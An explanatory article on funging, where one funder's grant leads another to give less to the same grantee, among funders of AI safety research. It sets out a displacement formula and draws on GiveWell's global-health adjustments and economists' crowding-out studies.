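# Funging and displacement between funders of AI safety research

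## Funders of AI safety research and what funging means

A donor gives $100,000 to a research group that studies how to catch AI models in deception. Another funder had planned to give the same group $300,000 this year. After learning of the gift, that funder decides that $300,000 is still the right total and gives only $200,000. The group receives the same amount as it would have without the donor's gift, and the second funder has $100,000 to spend elsewhere.

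Grantmakers use "funging," from "fungible," to describe what happens when a grant leads another funder to give less to the same grantee, which frees that money for other uses. Economists call it crowding out. It matters in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, because a handful of donors pay for most of the independent research and often support the same groups.

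### The basic terms

A grant's counterfactual value is the difference in value between what happens with the grant and what would have happened without it. In the example, the group does the same research either way, so the donor's $100,000 has in effect paid for the next use, meaning whatever the second funder does with the freed money, probably without the donor knowing what that was. The money might go to a safety group almost as good as the first or, if the funder also works in global health, it might buy malaria nets.

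Funging can be partial. If the second funder had cut its grant by only $40,000, the group would have gained $60,000, and the donor would in effect have funded $60,000 of the group's research and $40,000 of the second funder's next use of the money. The opposite effect, called crowding in or leverage, happens when a grant leads other funders to give more to the same grantee, for instance because they see the first gift as a sign of quality or had promised to match it.

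A funder can have good reason to cut its grant after another donor gives. Suppose the group could hire three strong researchers for $300,000, but a fourth would need a manager the group does not have. Its room for more funding, the amount of additional money it could use well, is then about $300,000. Only the first three hires clear the second funder's funding bar, the lowest expected value per dollar at which it will still make a grant. Once the donor has paid for one researcher, the last $100,000 of the planned grant would go to the fourth hire, so the funder withholds it. If the group had had room for $1 million, the same gift might have displaced nothing. Funding bars can be high. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, expects to keep refusing many proposals, even good ones, to prioritize its most important bets (*We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026).

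People confuse funging with two other things. One is a grantee moving its own money between projects. Suppose a donor earmarks $100,000 for a group's work on deception, and the group, which would have done that work anyway, shifts $100,000 of its unrestricted money to a new office. The earmark hasn't increased the group's work on deception, but no other funder has changed its plans, and the group has $100,000 more than it would have had. The other is double payment, where two funders each give $100,000 for the same $100,000 study because neither knows of the other. Neither has withdrawn money, so there is no funging at first. If the group carries the surplus into the next year and its funders then reduce their renewals, the displacement happens at that point.

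### Who pays for AI safety research

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest funder of AI safety research. It began as a giving vehicle for Good Ventures, the foundation through which Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, give away his Facebook fortune, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* Most of its money still comes from the couple. By its own count, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and in September 2026 it was on track to commit over $1 billion for the year. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organization under Geoffrey Irving. It also directed more than $200 million from other donors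 in 2025 across all its causes, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

The estimates below come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest by the grant platform Manifund that was last updated on November 1, 2026. Many are best guesses, and some money appears in two rows because one funder gives through another.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | How applicants reach it |
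|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Mostly its own research; some open calls |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | No route for AI safety work |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Mostly its own research; occasional calls |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Mostly its own research |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100M | No unsolicited requests |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Open applications |
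| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Open applications |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M | No open application |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Calls for proposals |
| BlueDot Impact, GTR AI Safety Fund, Manifund, Transformative AI Fund | $7M | $33M | Open applications |

The columns add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient's share falls from about 72 percent to about 54 percent. Both shares are rough, because the $409 million includes two of Coefficient's funds and is higher than its own count of $351 million, and because the 2026 total relies on a guess about the OpenAI Foundation.

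Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, is the other long-standing donor. He gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which evaluates applicants and leaves him to pay the grants. Manifund reports that SFF's homepage puts its lifetime total at about $216 million, and subtracting $64 million for 2026 leaves about $152 million for 2019 through 2025. The round totals in Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* add up to a similar amount. They run from $2 million in 2019 to about $24 million in 2024, and with the $34.92 million expected from the 2025 round they sum to about $146 million. That sum includes $9.62 million from a separate program, Lightspeed Grants, and probably omits grants that SFF arranged outside its rounds. Most of the money goes to AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) attributes to AI about $29 million of the $34.33 million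 that SFF's evaluators recommended in 2025. In 2026 Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a donor to SFF's main round, contributing $29 million alongside Tallinn's $34 million.

Several smaller organizations pool or direct other donors' money. Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy individuals and also runs its own funds. The Astralis Foundation draws on more than a dozen donors and refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which the former portfolio manager JueYan Zhang started in 2023, specializes in urgent gaps. The Transformative AI Fund replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026.

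Governments and companies often fund the same research. The UK government's AI Security Institute created the Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million for research on making AI systems do what their makers intend. Its backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and Zhang's fund, and OpenAI pledged $7.5 million in February 2026, according to Business Today (2026). Two US federal science agencies, DARPA and the NSF, offer universities awards of about $1.5 million each through a program called AI Forge. The chipmaker Nvidia has committed computing time that it values at $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. The table excludes all of this funding, as well as what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

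The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is the biggest newcomer. Wojciech Zaremba, its head of AI resilience, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* in June 2026 that the foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in grants and expected to invest over $1 billion across several programs within a year. Only part of that money will go to safety research in the narrow sense, because "AI model safety" is one of four areas under the resilience heading, alongside biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. By November, the foundation had not published a list of these grants.

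Employees of AI companies could eventually outspend every funder in the table. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Anthropic's seven cofounders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and that other employees have committed shares that could be worth billions, which the company says it will match. Forbes then estimated each cofounder's wealth at $3.7 billion, which would make the founders' pledge alone worth about $21 billion. Nobody knows how much of it will reach AI safety, or when. The prospect can already affect grants, since a funder that expects Anthropic's staff to support a group in 2027 has a reason to give that group less now. Coefficient is instead giving more now, partly so that organizations will be large enough to use the new money well when it comes.

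### Why the field is prone to funging

More than half of the money comes from Coefficient, so almost any established group that a donor supports is likely to have a Coefficient grant or an application for one. The table understates this concentration because Moskovitz's money reaches grantees not only through Coefficient but also through SFF and Lightcone Commons, a new joint funding round to which Tallinn also contributes. Growth has not yet brought in many new decision-makers. The compiler of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) remarked on the forum LessWrong that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders have been in the field for a long time.

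These funders also support many of the same groups. In 2025 SFF's evaluators recommended $289,000 for MATS, which trains new safety researchers, and $919,000 for the research group FAR AI, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Open Philanthropy's support over two to three years was $60 million for MATS and $25 million for FAR AI, according to talk notes by the head of Manifund (2025). If Open Philanthropy cut its support for MATS by half a percent, or for FAR AI by less than 4 percent, it would cancel out SFF's contribution to that group, and an outsider would be unlikely to notice. SFF has some protection because $719,000 of the FAR AI money was a matching pledge, payable only if other people donate.

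Funders also refer applicants to one another. BlueDot Impact, which makes small early grants, introduces its grantees to Coefficient and Longview for later funding. SFF publishes a list of worthwhile grants beyond what Tallinn paid for, so that other donors can fund them (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round*, 2025). This sharing helps good projects find money, but it also means that several funders consider the same budget at about the same time, and each can see that another might cover it.

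Funders often cannot see who else intends to pay. Manifund estimates that none of the five funders that expect to give $100 million or more in 2026 takes general applications for AI safety work, and that those that do account for about 8 percent of the expected total. Much of the rest is arranged in private conversations. Even finished grants can be hard to find. When Manifund checked Coefficient's public database, the database lacked both the $160 million for Resolution and a grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, a technical safety lab. A small donor therefore has little way of knowing whether a larger funder was about to pay, while the larger funder can ask the grantee what it has already raised. A funder that never hears of a gift cannot react to it, so in that case double payment is a more likely mistake than funging. But when each funder suspects that another will step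 in, each has a reason to wait. The head of Manifund lists this problem, "funder chicken", among the pitfalls of current grantmaking.

Some grants are much less exposed to funging. Good Ventures doesn't fund certain kinds of work, such as that of some conservative groups active in AI policy, so it has no grant to withdraw when another donor funds them. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) adds that money is less fungible in policy work, where the donor's identity affects how much influence a group has. For example, a European policy group benefits from a recognizably European funder, and an American foundation can't fill that role. Many of Coefficient's top grantees also want less than half of their budget to come from any one source, so a dollar from another donor can unlock about a dollar from Good Ventures, an effect called crowding in.

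How much a donor loses to funging depends on how much better the chosen grant is than whatever the displaced money funds instead. In the same 2025 article, Coefficient Giving estimated that it could typically point outside donors to opportunities 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. If a donor funds an opportunity 3 times as cost-effective, but the gift fully displaces Good Ventures money that then goes to a marginal grant, the donor has in effect funded the marginal grant and lost two-thirds of the expected value. The estimate comes from an appeal to new donors, and it predates the near-tripling of Coefficient's AI safety giving in 2026, which may have changed what a marginal grant achieves. Good Ventures had also passed over some of the opportunities behind the estimate, so gifts to those would have displaced little of its money.

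## Calculating a grant's value when it displaces other money

Suppose a donor gives one dollar to a research group, and other funders respond by withdrawing f dollars from it. The group ends up with 1 − f dollars more than it would have had, and the other funders have f dollars to spend elsewhere. If a dollar does g units of good at the group and n units in the next use, the donor's dollar is worth:

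(1 − f) × g + f × n

Here f is the displacement rate. It is 0 if no other funder reacts to the gift and 1 if the other funders withdraw as much as the donor gave. For the donor who gave $100,000 to the group studying deception, f was 1 because the second funder cut its grant by $100,000. If the cut had been $40,000, f would have been 0.4.

If g is 10 for a group and n is 4 for the next use, a donor's dollar is worth 10 when there is no displacement. If other funders withdraw 50 cents in response, the group gains only 50 cents, which produces 5 units, and the withdrawn 50 cents produces 2 units in its next use, for a total of 7. With full displacement, the dollar is worth 4 regardless of g.

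Writing the same formula as g − f × (g − n) makes it easier to see that the loss depends on how much money the gift displaces and how much worse the next use is than the grantee. If the next use is just as good, funging loses no value, even when f is 1, and if the next use is better, funging adds value. With n at 12 and half the money displaced, the dollar is worth 11. That could happen when the displaced funder knows of a strong project that the donor has never heard of.

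A donor can also calculate how much displacement would make a grant worse than an alternative. If the donor has another option worth 6 per dollar that displaces nothing, the group with g of 10 and n of 4 is the better choice only if f is below two-thirds.

Donors rarely know the displacement rate f in advance, so in practice they use a probability. If there is a 30 percent chance that another funder would have covered the whole grant, and otherwise nobody would have, the expected displacement rate is 0.3. The value of g refers to the extra dollars the group receives, so it can depend on the size of the gift. A group's first $300,000 may pay for excellent researchers and its next $300,000 for weaker ones, in which case g for a large gift should be an average of the two.

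### Money that a grant draws in

The best-documented use of this method comes from global health. GiveWell, a nonprofit that recommends several hundred million dollars in grants each year, has tried for more than a decade to account for how its money affects other funders. In 2018 it explained its approach with an invented case. A charity spends $5,000 on "magic pills," which causes a government to spend another $5,000 distributing them. The pills save 1,000 lives. If the government had not paid for the distribution, it would have spent its $5,000 on something that saved 250 lives.

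GiveWell has handled such cases in three ways. In 2011 it included every cost, whoever paid it, so the pills cost $10,000 and each life saved cost $10. GiveWell (2011) even counted donated drugs at their market price. GiveWell thought this method was the simplest and least prone to error, given how little it understood about how other funders would react. From 2014 through 2016 it discounted the government's money by 50 percent, because the government's alternative was half as effective. The total cost was then $7,500, or $7.50 per life. Since late 2017 it has counted only the charity's own $5,000 as a cost and subtracted the 250 lives that the government would have saved anyway. The charity then saves 750 lives for $5,000, or about $6.67 per life.

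This last method is the displacement formula with a negative f. Each dollar from the charity draws in one dollar from the government, so f is −1. The program saves 0.1 lives per dollar (g), and the government's alternative saves 0.05 (n). The charity's dollar is therefore worth 2 × 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.15 lives, or one life per $6.67. Setting g at 0.2 because the charity paid only half of the bill would count the government's dollar twice, since doubling g already counts it once.

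The older methods misvalue the government's money. Counting all costs equally is right only if the government's alternative is as good as the pills, in which case each charity dollar saves 2 × 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.1 lives, or $10 per life. The 50 percent discount is closer, but it compares the government's alternative with the 0.1 lives that an average dollar in the program saves, when the charity's own dollar saves 0.15. Measured against 0.15, a government dollar should count as a third of a charity dollar, which again gives a cost of $6.67 per life.

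When GiveWell applied the new method to its recommended charities, the results ranged from 0.8 to 2 times what it would have estimated by counting all costs equally. The lowest figure was for the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which buys bednets. GiveWell thought there was about a 40 percent chance that a marginal net distribution would go unfunded without AMF. It put the chance at about 70 percent for seasonal malaria chemoprevention, which gives young children preventive medicine each month during the malaria season. Those guesses imply displacement rates of up to 0.6 for nets and 0.3 for the medicine.

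The highest figure was for the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, a deworming charity. Governments and drug companies paid about 60 percent of the cost of the programs it supported. If the charity brought in all of that money, f was −1.5. Doubling the estimate is then consistent with the money's next use being about a third as valuable as deworming.

GiveWell warned that these adjustments involved more guesswork than most of its analysis. It was unsure how likely other funders were to step in and what governments would otherwise do with their money. It roughly guessed that government spending was about 75 percent as cost-effective as giving cash to poor households. The method also covered only the short run, so it left out the value of a charity proving that a program works and later handing it over to a government.

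### What GiveWell does now

GiveWell still uses the 2017 method, but it now estimates the chance of displacement separately for each place. The value of the displaced money's next use depends mainly on which funder is displaced. GiveWell's *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* (2024) shows the calculation for Burkina Faso. Before any adjustment for other funders, a dollar spent on the medicine there produces 0.105 units of value, where one unit is the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year. GiveWell estimated a 50 percent chance that one of two large malaria funders, the Global Fund or the US President's Malaria Initiative (PMI), would otherwise have paid. It valued their next use of the money at 0.015 units per dollar. The formula gives 0.5 × 0.105 + 0.5 × 0.015 = 0.06, which is 43 percent less than 0.105 and matches GiveWell's adjustment.

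Money that the grant draws in matters much less in this case. Every $1 million from the charity leads Burkina Faso's government to contribute about $118,000 in staff time and similar resources. GiveWell's main estimate already includes the benefit of those resources, so GiveWell subtracts only what they would have achieved elsewhere, a deduction of 0.3 percent.

The 43 percent reduction depends more on f, the chance of replacement, than on the value of the two funders' next use of the money. If that next use were worth nothing, the reduction would be 50 percent. If it were worth twice what GiveWell assumed, the reduction would be 36 percent. If f were 25 percent, the reduction would be 21 percent, and at 75 percent it would be 64 percent. When the next use is far worse than the grantee, a donor should spend most of their research time estimating f.

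In *The fungibility question*, a 2024 blog post, GiveWell estimated a 20 percent chance that the Global Fund or PMI would replace its money in the Nigerian state of Sokoto and a 65 percent chance in Togo. It valued those funders' next use of their money at about 14 percent of the medicine program's value. The formula therefore reduces the grant's value by about 17 percent in Sokoto and 56 percent in Togo. GiveWell's final estimates were about 30 times the value of cash transfers in Sokoto and 11 times in Togo. Funging explains a good part of that gap, but alone it would make Sokoto less than twice as cost-effective as Togo. When a reader asked why the Sokoto figure was 20 percent and not 5 or 80, a staff member replied that the estimates were "necessarily subjective guesses."

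Funging reduces a grant's value less when the displaced money goes to a moderately good use. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation*, a write-up of a $96 million grant for nets in December 2024, puts the chance of funging at 15 to 25 percent, depending on the country. The resulting discounts were only about 10 to 16 percent, partly because GiveWell rated the Global Fund's average program at roughly five times the value of cash. For Zambia, GiveWell estimated a 25 percent chance of funging but thought anything from 0 to 50 percent was plausible. In a clearer case, GiveWell paid for delivering nets in the Congolese province of Ituri in August 2025 and did not believe any other funder would fill the gap, which puts f close to 0.

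According to GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026), a much larger grant of $276 million, approved in May 2026, will buy 92 million nets for the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but GiveWell expects it to add only about 46 million to the number distributed. Without the grant, the Global Fund would have spent about $115 million on buying and delivering nets. With it, GiveWell expects the Global Fund to spend about the same amount on delivery alone, so the grant displaces almost no money from the campaigns. It adds fewer nets than it buys because Global Fund money that would have bought nets will pay for delivery instead. The cost per additional net is therefore $276 million divided by 46 million, or $6. Dividing by 92 million would give a misleading $3.

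The same mistake is easy to make in AI safety. If a donor pays for a lab's researchers and another funder moves its grant from salaries to computing time, the lab's budget still grows by the full gift. But the donor can't count all of those researchers' work as additional, since the lab would have hired some of them anyway. The right value for g is what the larger budget adds to the lab's research.

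GiveWell is also unsure how other funders will react to a grant of this size, which makes GiveWell the largest funder of nets in the country. In *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* (December 2025), GiveWell gave itself 5 out of 10 for investigating how its decisions affect other funders. It had commissioned an outside review for $197,000 but postponed most other work on the subject after the United States cut foreign aid. Some of its recent grants are recoverable, meaning that if US money returns before a campaign begins, the charity must give back whatever it hasn't spent, and GiveWell can decide how to use it next.

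### What determines the value of the next use

The donor judges how much the displaced funder's use of the freed money is worth. For Burkina Faso, GiveWell looked at how the Global Fund had used reallocated money between 2017 and 2019. GiveWell rated the Global Fund's HIV spending at 1.1 times the value of cash, its tuberculosis spending at 3.2 times, and its malaria programs at 0.5 to 13.6 times. The average, weighted by how likely the Global Fund was to choose each option, was 4.6 times. A donor who cared more about HIV would calculate a higher n for the same spending.

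For a funder that ranks projects and pays for the best ones first, n is close to its funding bar. GiveWell (2021) gives the example of a donor who sends $50 to GiveWell's most cost-effective charity, a vitamin A program. GiveWell was going to fill that program's budget anyway, so it gives the program $50 less and passes the money to the next charity on its list. The bar fell from 8 times GiveWell's benchmark, which is roughly the value of giving cash to very poor people (GiveWell, 2025), to 6 times by May 2026 (GiveWell, 2026). The value of a gift that fully displaced GiveWell's marginal money therefore fell by about a quarter in six months, even if nothing had changed at the charity that received it.

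Flynn-Do (2022), in *Giving Multipliers*, extended this reasoning to a community of funders. The analysis, written for the donor organization Founders Pledge, treats Open Philanthropy, GiveWell and similar funders as one agent with a shared budget and opinions. If this agent would have funded a project anyway, an outside gift to that project is worth only as much as the best project the agent has not yet funded. Among the projects it would have funded, giving to its favorite is therefore no better than giving to its least favorite.

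Flynn-Do acknowledged that real funders disagree about which projects are best, that some hear of opportunities others never see, and that a project may need to appeal to only one funder to get funded. These objections to the model apply strongly to AI safety, where funders arrange much of their giving in private. The model is still a useful warning that a gift to a popular group may be worth no more than a marginal grant.

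The same formula applies to AI safety, but with different numbers from GiveWell's. The closest equivalent is Coefficient Giving's estimate that it could point outside donors to opportunities 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. If the freed money goes to one of those marginal grants, n is between a fifth and a half of g. A donor who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Good Ventures would otherwise have paid should then expect to lose 25 to 40 percent of the gift's value. This assumes the freed money stays in AI safety, but it could go to global health, since Coefficient also helped pay for the Congolese nets. A donor who cares only about AI would give no value to money spent there, while one who also cares about global health might be content.

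A large gift can free more money than the next project can use. Suppose it frees $10 million, and the displaced funder's next project can use $4 million of that at 6 units per dollar. If the remaining $6 million goes to a project worth 5 units per dollar, n is the weighted average, 5.4 units per dollar.

The displaced funder might also save the money, in which case n depends on what it will buy later, including any investment returns. If $1 grows to $1.10 before the funder spends it on a grant worth 4 per dollar, n is 4.4. If the best opportunities have gone by then and the grant is worth only 3 per dollar, n is 3.3. A lot of new money may be coming to AI safety. If Anthropic's employees give billions of dollars to the field, funders will probably lower their bars, and a dollar saved until then will achieve less. If a displaced donor instead spends the money on themselves, n is close to 0.

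Freed money can also displace a third funder's money. Suppose a gift to a small lab leads one funder to withdraw 50 cents for every dollar given and spend it on a training program. A larger funder then cuts its own grant to that program by half of the amount the program received. If the training program is worth 6 per dollar and the larger funder's next use is worth 2, the first funder's freed money is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 4 per dollar. If g is 10, the original gift is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 per dollar, the same as in the earlier example. In effect, half of the gift goes to the lab, a quarter to the training program and a quarter to the larger funder's next use, which the donor may never learn about.

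Each further link applies the same formula to the money the previous funder withdrew. If every funder withdraws half, the later links soon matter little, because only an eighth of the gift gets past the third funder. If every funder withdraws the full amount, all of the value comes from the end of the chain, where someone pays for something that would not otherwise have happened.

GiveWell's treatment of Gavi, an international alliance that pays for vaccines, is a real example of such a chain. GiveWell values money displaced from Gavi at about twice the value of cash. This is less than half the value it gives to displaced Global Fund money, because Gavi has usually raised what it needs. If Gavi would have met its target either way, a dollar it no longer needs stays with its donors, mostly the governments of rich countries, and the next use is whatever those governments do with it.

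### When the donor thinks the next use is worthless or harmful

A donor may have a low opinion of the displaced funder's other grants. The table below keeps g at 10 and varies how much the donor values that funder's next use of the money. It includes a case of crowding in, where each dollar given draws one dollar away from that use.

| Donor's view of the next use | Draws in $1 (f = −1) | No displacement (f = 0) | Half displaced (f = 0.5) | Fully displaced (f = 1) |
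|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than the grantee (n = 12) | 8 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| As good (n = 10) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Worse (n = 4) | 16 | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Worthless (n = 0) | 20 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Harmful (n = −5) | 25 | 10 | 2.5 | −5 |

If the next use is worthless, the gift loses value in direct proportion to the displacement rate, f. If the next use is harmful, a gift to an excellent group can do more harm than good. This happens when f exceeds two-thirds if n is −5, and when f exceeds one-half if n is −10, where a dollar in the next use does as much harm as a dollar at the group does good.

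Displaced money could realistically go to work the donor considers harmful, because people in AI safety disagree about which work helps. Suppose a donor believes that certain kinds of safety research mainly speed up the development of dangerous AI. If their gift to a group they admire frees a larger funder to pay for more of that research, they may regret the gift. Another donor who likes the larger funder's judgment could be satisfied with the same gift, even if it displaced the same amount.

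When a grant displaces other money, it is cautious to assume that money's next use is worthless, because this makes the grant look worse. But the same assumption makes a grant that attracts money look better. In the table, it raises the value of a grant that attracts a matching dollar from 16 to 20. Ben Millwood, a reader of GiveWell's blog, raised this point in a 2024 comment, and a staff member answered that GiveWell does not treat displaced money as wasted. Grantees and funders who advertise how much money they have attracted often leave out what it would have done elsewhere. If it would have gone to something better than the grantee, attracting it made the grant less valuable.

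A donor who distrusts another funder does best to make grants that this funder would never make, such as those to the conservative AI policy groups that Good Ventures avoids. These grants don't free up any of the funder's money, so their value doesn't depend on the donor's opinion of the funder's other grants.

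## Evidence on how much money grants displace

No published study measures the displacement rate, f, in AI safety. Economists have measured it in other fields for decades, mostly by checking whether private donations to a charity fall when a government funds that charity. Their estimates range from below 0 to about 1, so a donor in AI safety has to judge which estimates apply to a field with a few large, well-informed funders.

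### Why theory predicts full displacement

The economist Peter Warr set out the standard theory in the early 1980s, and Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian developed it in 1986. They assumed that donors care about the total a cause receives and how much money they have left for everything else, but not about who gives.

Suppose a funder has $1 million and wants a research group to receive 30 percent of the money available, meaning the funder's budget plus whatever others give the group. If nobody else gives, the funder gives $300,000. Now suppose the government taxes the funder $100,000 and grants that money to the group. The funder has $900,000 left and the group already has $100,000, so the money available is still $1 million. The funder still wants the group to have $300,000, so it gives $200,000. The $100,000 grant has reduced the funder's giving by $100,000, so f is 1.

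A gift from a new donor works slightly differently because it doesn't shrink the funder's budget. If the donor gives $100,000, the money available rises to $1.1 million and the funder wants the group to have $330,000. The funder therefore gives $230,000, which is $70,000 less than before, so f is 0.7. With only one other funder, f in this model is 1 minus the fraction of an extra dollar that the funder would have given to the group. A large foundation might give a single group only one cent of each extra dollar, which would put f at 0.99. This is a strong theoretical reason to expect heavy funging in AI safety.

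The prediction fails if the funder never learns of the gift, or if the gift is larger than the grant the funder had planned, since the funder can't cut its grant below zero. A gift of $500,000 to the same group could displace at most the planned $300,000, for an f of 0.6. If the government raises the money by taxing people who never supported the group, its existing donors are no poorer and won't cut their giving by the full amount. The prediction also depends on one dollar being as useful to the group as another, which isn't true if the new donor pays for work that the funder would never have supported.

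James Andreoni showed in 1988 that the model couldn't explain many simple facts about giving. By 1990 he had developed an alternative in which people also get a "warm glow" from their own contribution. Someone who enjoys having personally given $300 to a shelter won't treat a government grant as a full replacement, so f falls below 1. This probably matters less for professional grantmakers, whose job is to get as much as possible out of a budget, but they may still want credit for a successful group or enough involvement to influence it.

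### Charities that stop asking

A simple comparison of grants and donations can mislead because the same event often raises both. After a hurricane, a homeless shelter may receive more from both the government and the public, which makes it look as if the grant attracted the donations. In *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, Andreoni and Payne (2011) tried to isolate changes in grants that were unrelated to need. They used 1985 to 2002 tax returns from 8,062 American charities, mostly in human services and housing, and predicted each charity's government grants from the seniority of its state's members of Congress. Seniority can affect how much federal money reaches a state, but it has no obvious effect on what donors think of a local shelter.

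In the simple comparison, each extra dollar of grants was associated with 2.5 cents more in donations. In the corrected comparison, each extra dollar reduced donations by 76 cents.

Yet donors themselves hardly reacted to the grants. For each dollar of grants, charities cut fundraising spending by 14 cents. Each dollar of fundraising had brought in about $5.64, so the cut lost them about 80 cents in donations. That is slightly more than the whole decline in donations, which implies that they would have risen by about 4 cents if charities had kept fundraising as before. Andreoni and Payne suggest that managers regard fundraising as a necessary evil and do less of it when they can.

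The result depends on which charities the sample includes. Dropping one type of charity at a time gave estimates between 55 and 77 cents. Adding environmental charities raised the estimate to $1.26, including 36 cents from the donors' own reaction.

Few AI safety groups depend on mass fundraising, but a group that receives a grant can still cut back its fundraising by applying for less. A group that has just received $1 million might skip a funding round or ask its main funder for a smaller renewal. The funder's money then goes elsewhere, even if the funder believes it never reacts to other people's gifts. Before giving, a donor can ask the group whether it would still apply to the same funders for the same amounts.

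### How foundations react

The public rarely knows how much a charity received from the government last year. Foundations are more likely to find out, so they are a better comparison for AI safety's funders. *Crowding Oot* (Andreoni and Payne, 2013), a working paper on about 12,200 Canadian charities that provide welfare and community services, separates money given by foundations and other charities from money given by the public.

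Each extra dollar of government money reduced the charities' private income by 83 to 98 cents. Income from foundations and other charities fell by 15 to 30 cents. Gifts from individuals fell by 19 to 36 cents, but only because the charities did less fundraising. With fundraising held constant, individuals gave more, perhaps because they took the government's support as a sign of quality. Andreoni and Payne think foundations already know how good a charity is, so they learn little from the grant and see less need to give.

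That interpretation relies on the higher estimates. Andreoni and Payne estimate that charities cut fundraising by 22 cents for each dollar of government money, and that a dollar of fundraising brought in 74 cents from foundations and other charities. Reduced fundraising would therefore explain about 16 cents of the decline in this income. The foundations' own reaction would explain the other 14 cents if the whole decline was 30 cents, but less than 1 cent if it was 17 cents, another of their estimates.

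Even the estimate of 30 cents displaced per government dollar could be too low for AI safety, because foundations supplied so little of these charities' money. The average charity received about $13,600 a year from foundations and other charities, compared with $87,700 from governments. An extra $10,000 from a government would have reduced that $13,600 by $1,500 to $3,000, or 11 to 22 percent. AI safety groups often get most of their budget from foundations, which therefore have much more to withdraw.

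Money displaced from a foundation may go to a better use than money displaced from public donors. When a charity stops asking the public for money, some of the lost donations may turn into household spending. A foundation's money is already set aside for charitable giving, so, as Andreoni and Payne point out, it will probably go to another charity.

### Grants that displaced little

Grants from Britain's National Lottery had a very different effect. *Do grants to charities crowd out other income?* (Andreoni, Payne and Smith, 2014) followed 5,071 applications that charities in England and Wales made to one lottery program between 2002 and 2005. Assessors scored the applications, but the committees that made the final decisions didn't follow the scores strictly, so some charities won grants while others with similar scores did not. Comparing the incomes of winners and losers shows how much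 other income the grants displaced. If the losers had found the same money elsewhere, their incomes would have kept up with the winners'.

For small charities, with incomes of £10,000 to £100,000, each £1 of grant money raised total income by £1.00 over five years, so the grants displaced almost no other income (f was about 0). For medium-sized charities, with incomes of up to £1 million, each £1 raised total income by £1.64, which suggests that the grants attracted other money. The grants had no clear effect on the income of larger charities, but they were often too small a part of the budget for an effect to show.

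The result for medium-sized charities is less certain than it looks. When Andreoni and colleagues compared only borderline applications considered at the same committee meeting, the winners had gained 48 pence per £1 after three years and £1.11 after five. The three-year figure alone would suggest that the grants displaced about half their value.

The table converts the main results into displacement rates. The ranges are approximate 95 percent confidence intervals, calculated from the published standard errors.

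| Money that could be displaced | Estimated f | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| US charities: donations | 0.76 | 0.2 to 1.3 |
| Canadian charities: all private income | 0.83 to 0.98 | 0.3 to 1.6 |
| Canadian charities: foundations and other charities only | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.0 to 0.6 |
| Small UK charities: all other income, five years | 0.00 | −0.3 to 0.3 |
| Medium UK charities: all other income, five years | −0.64 | −1.4 to 0.1 |
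| Medium UK charities: same, close decisions only | −0.11 | −1.0 to 0.8 |

Andreoni and colleagues think the lottery grants displaced little because most paid for new, distinct projects for which the charities may not have sought other money. The grants were also large for small charities, typically more than twice their annual income. After adjusting for other differences, charities that won grants were about 27 percent less likely to stop reporting income in a given period, so the grants may have helped them survive.

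These lottery grants are more like a first grant to a new AI safety group than like a gift to an established group such as MATS. If nobody else was about to fund the project, a first grant displaces little other money. A group that survives its first year can then approach larger funders.

### Why the estimates disagree

Researchers who have reviewed the wider literature haven't found one displacement rate that fits all of it. In *Government support and charitable donations*, De Wit and Bekkers (2017) pooled earlier estimates and concluded that whether government money crowds out donations depends on the context. In *Crowding-out or crowding-in*, De Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking compared four families of theory, from economic models of donors to accounts of how charities behave, and found that none adequately explained the evidence.

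Research methods explain part of the disagreement. Laboratory experiments tend to find more crowding out than studies of real donations. In a typical experiment, participants learn how much a "government" has contributed and immediately decide how much to give. Most real donors don't know how much public money a charity receives, so they can't react to it. Laboratory results may therefore overstate displacement among the public but be a better guide to professional funders, who can ask a grantee what it has raised. But funders can also move their money to many other causes, an option that participants in an experiment usually don't have.

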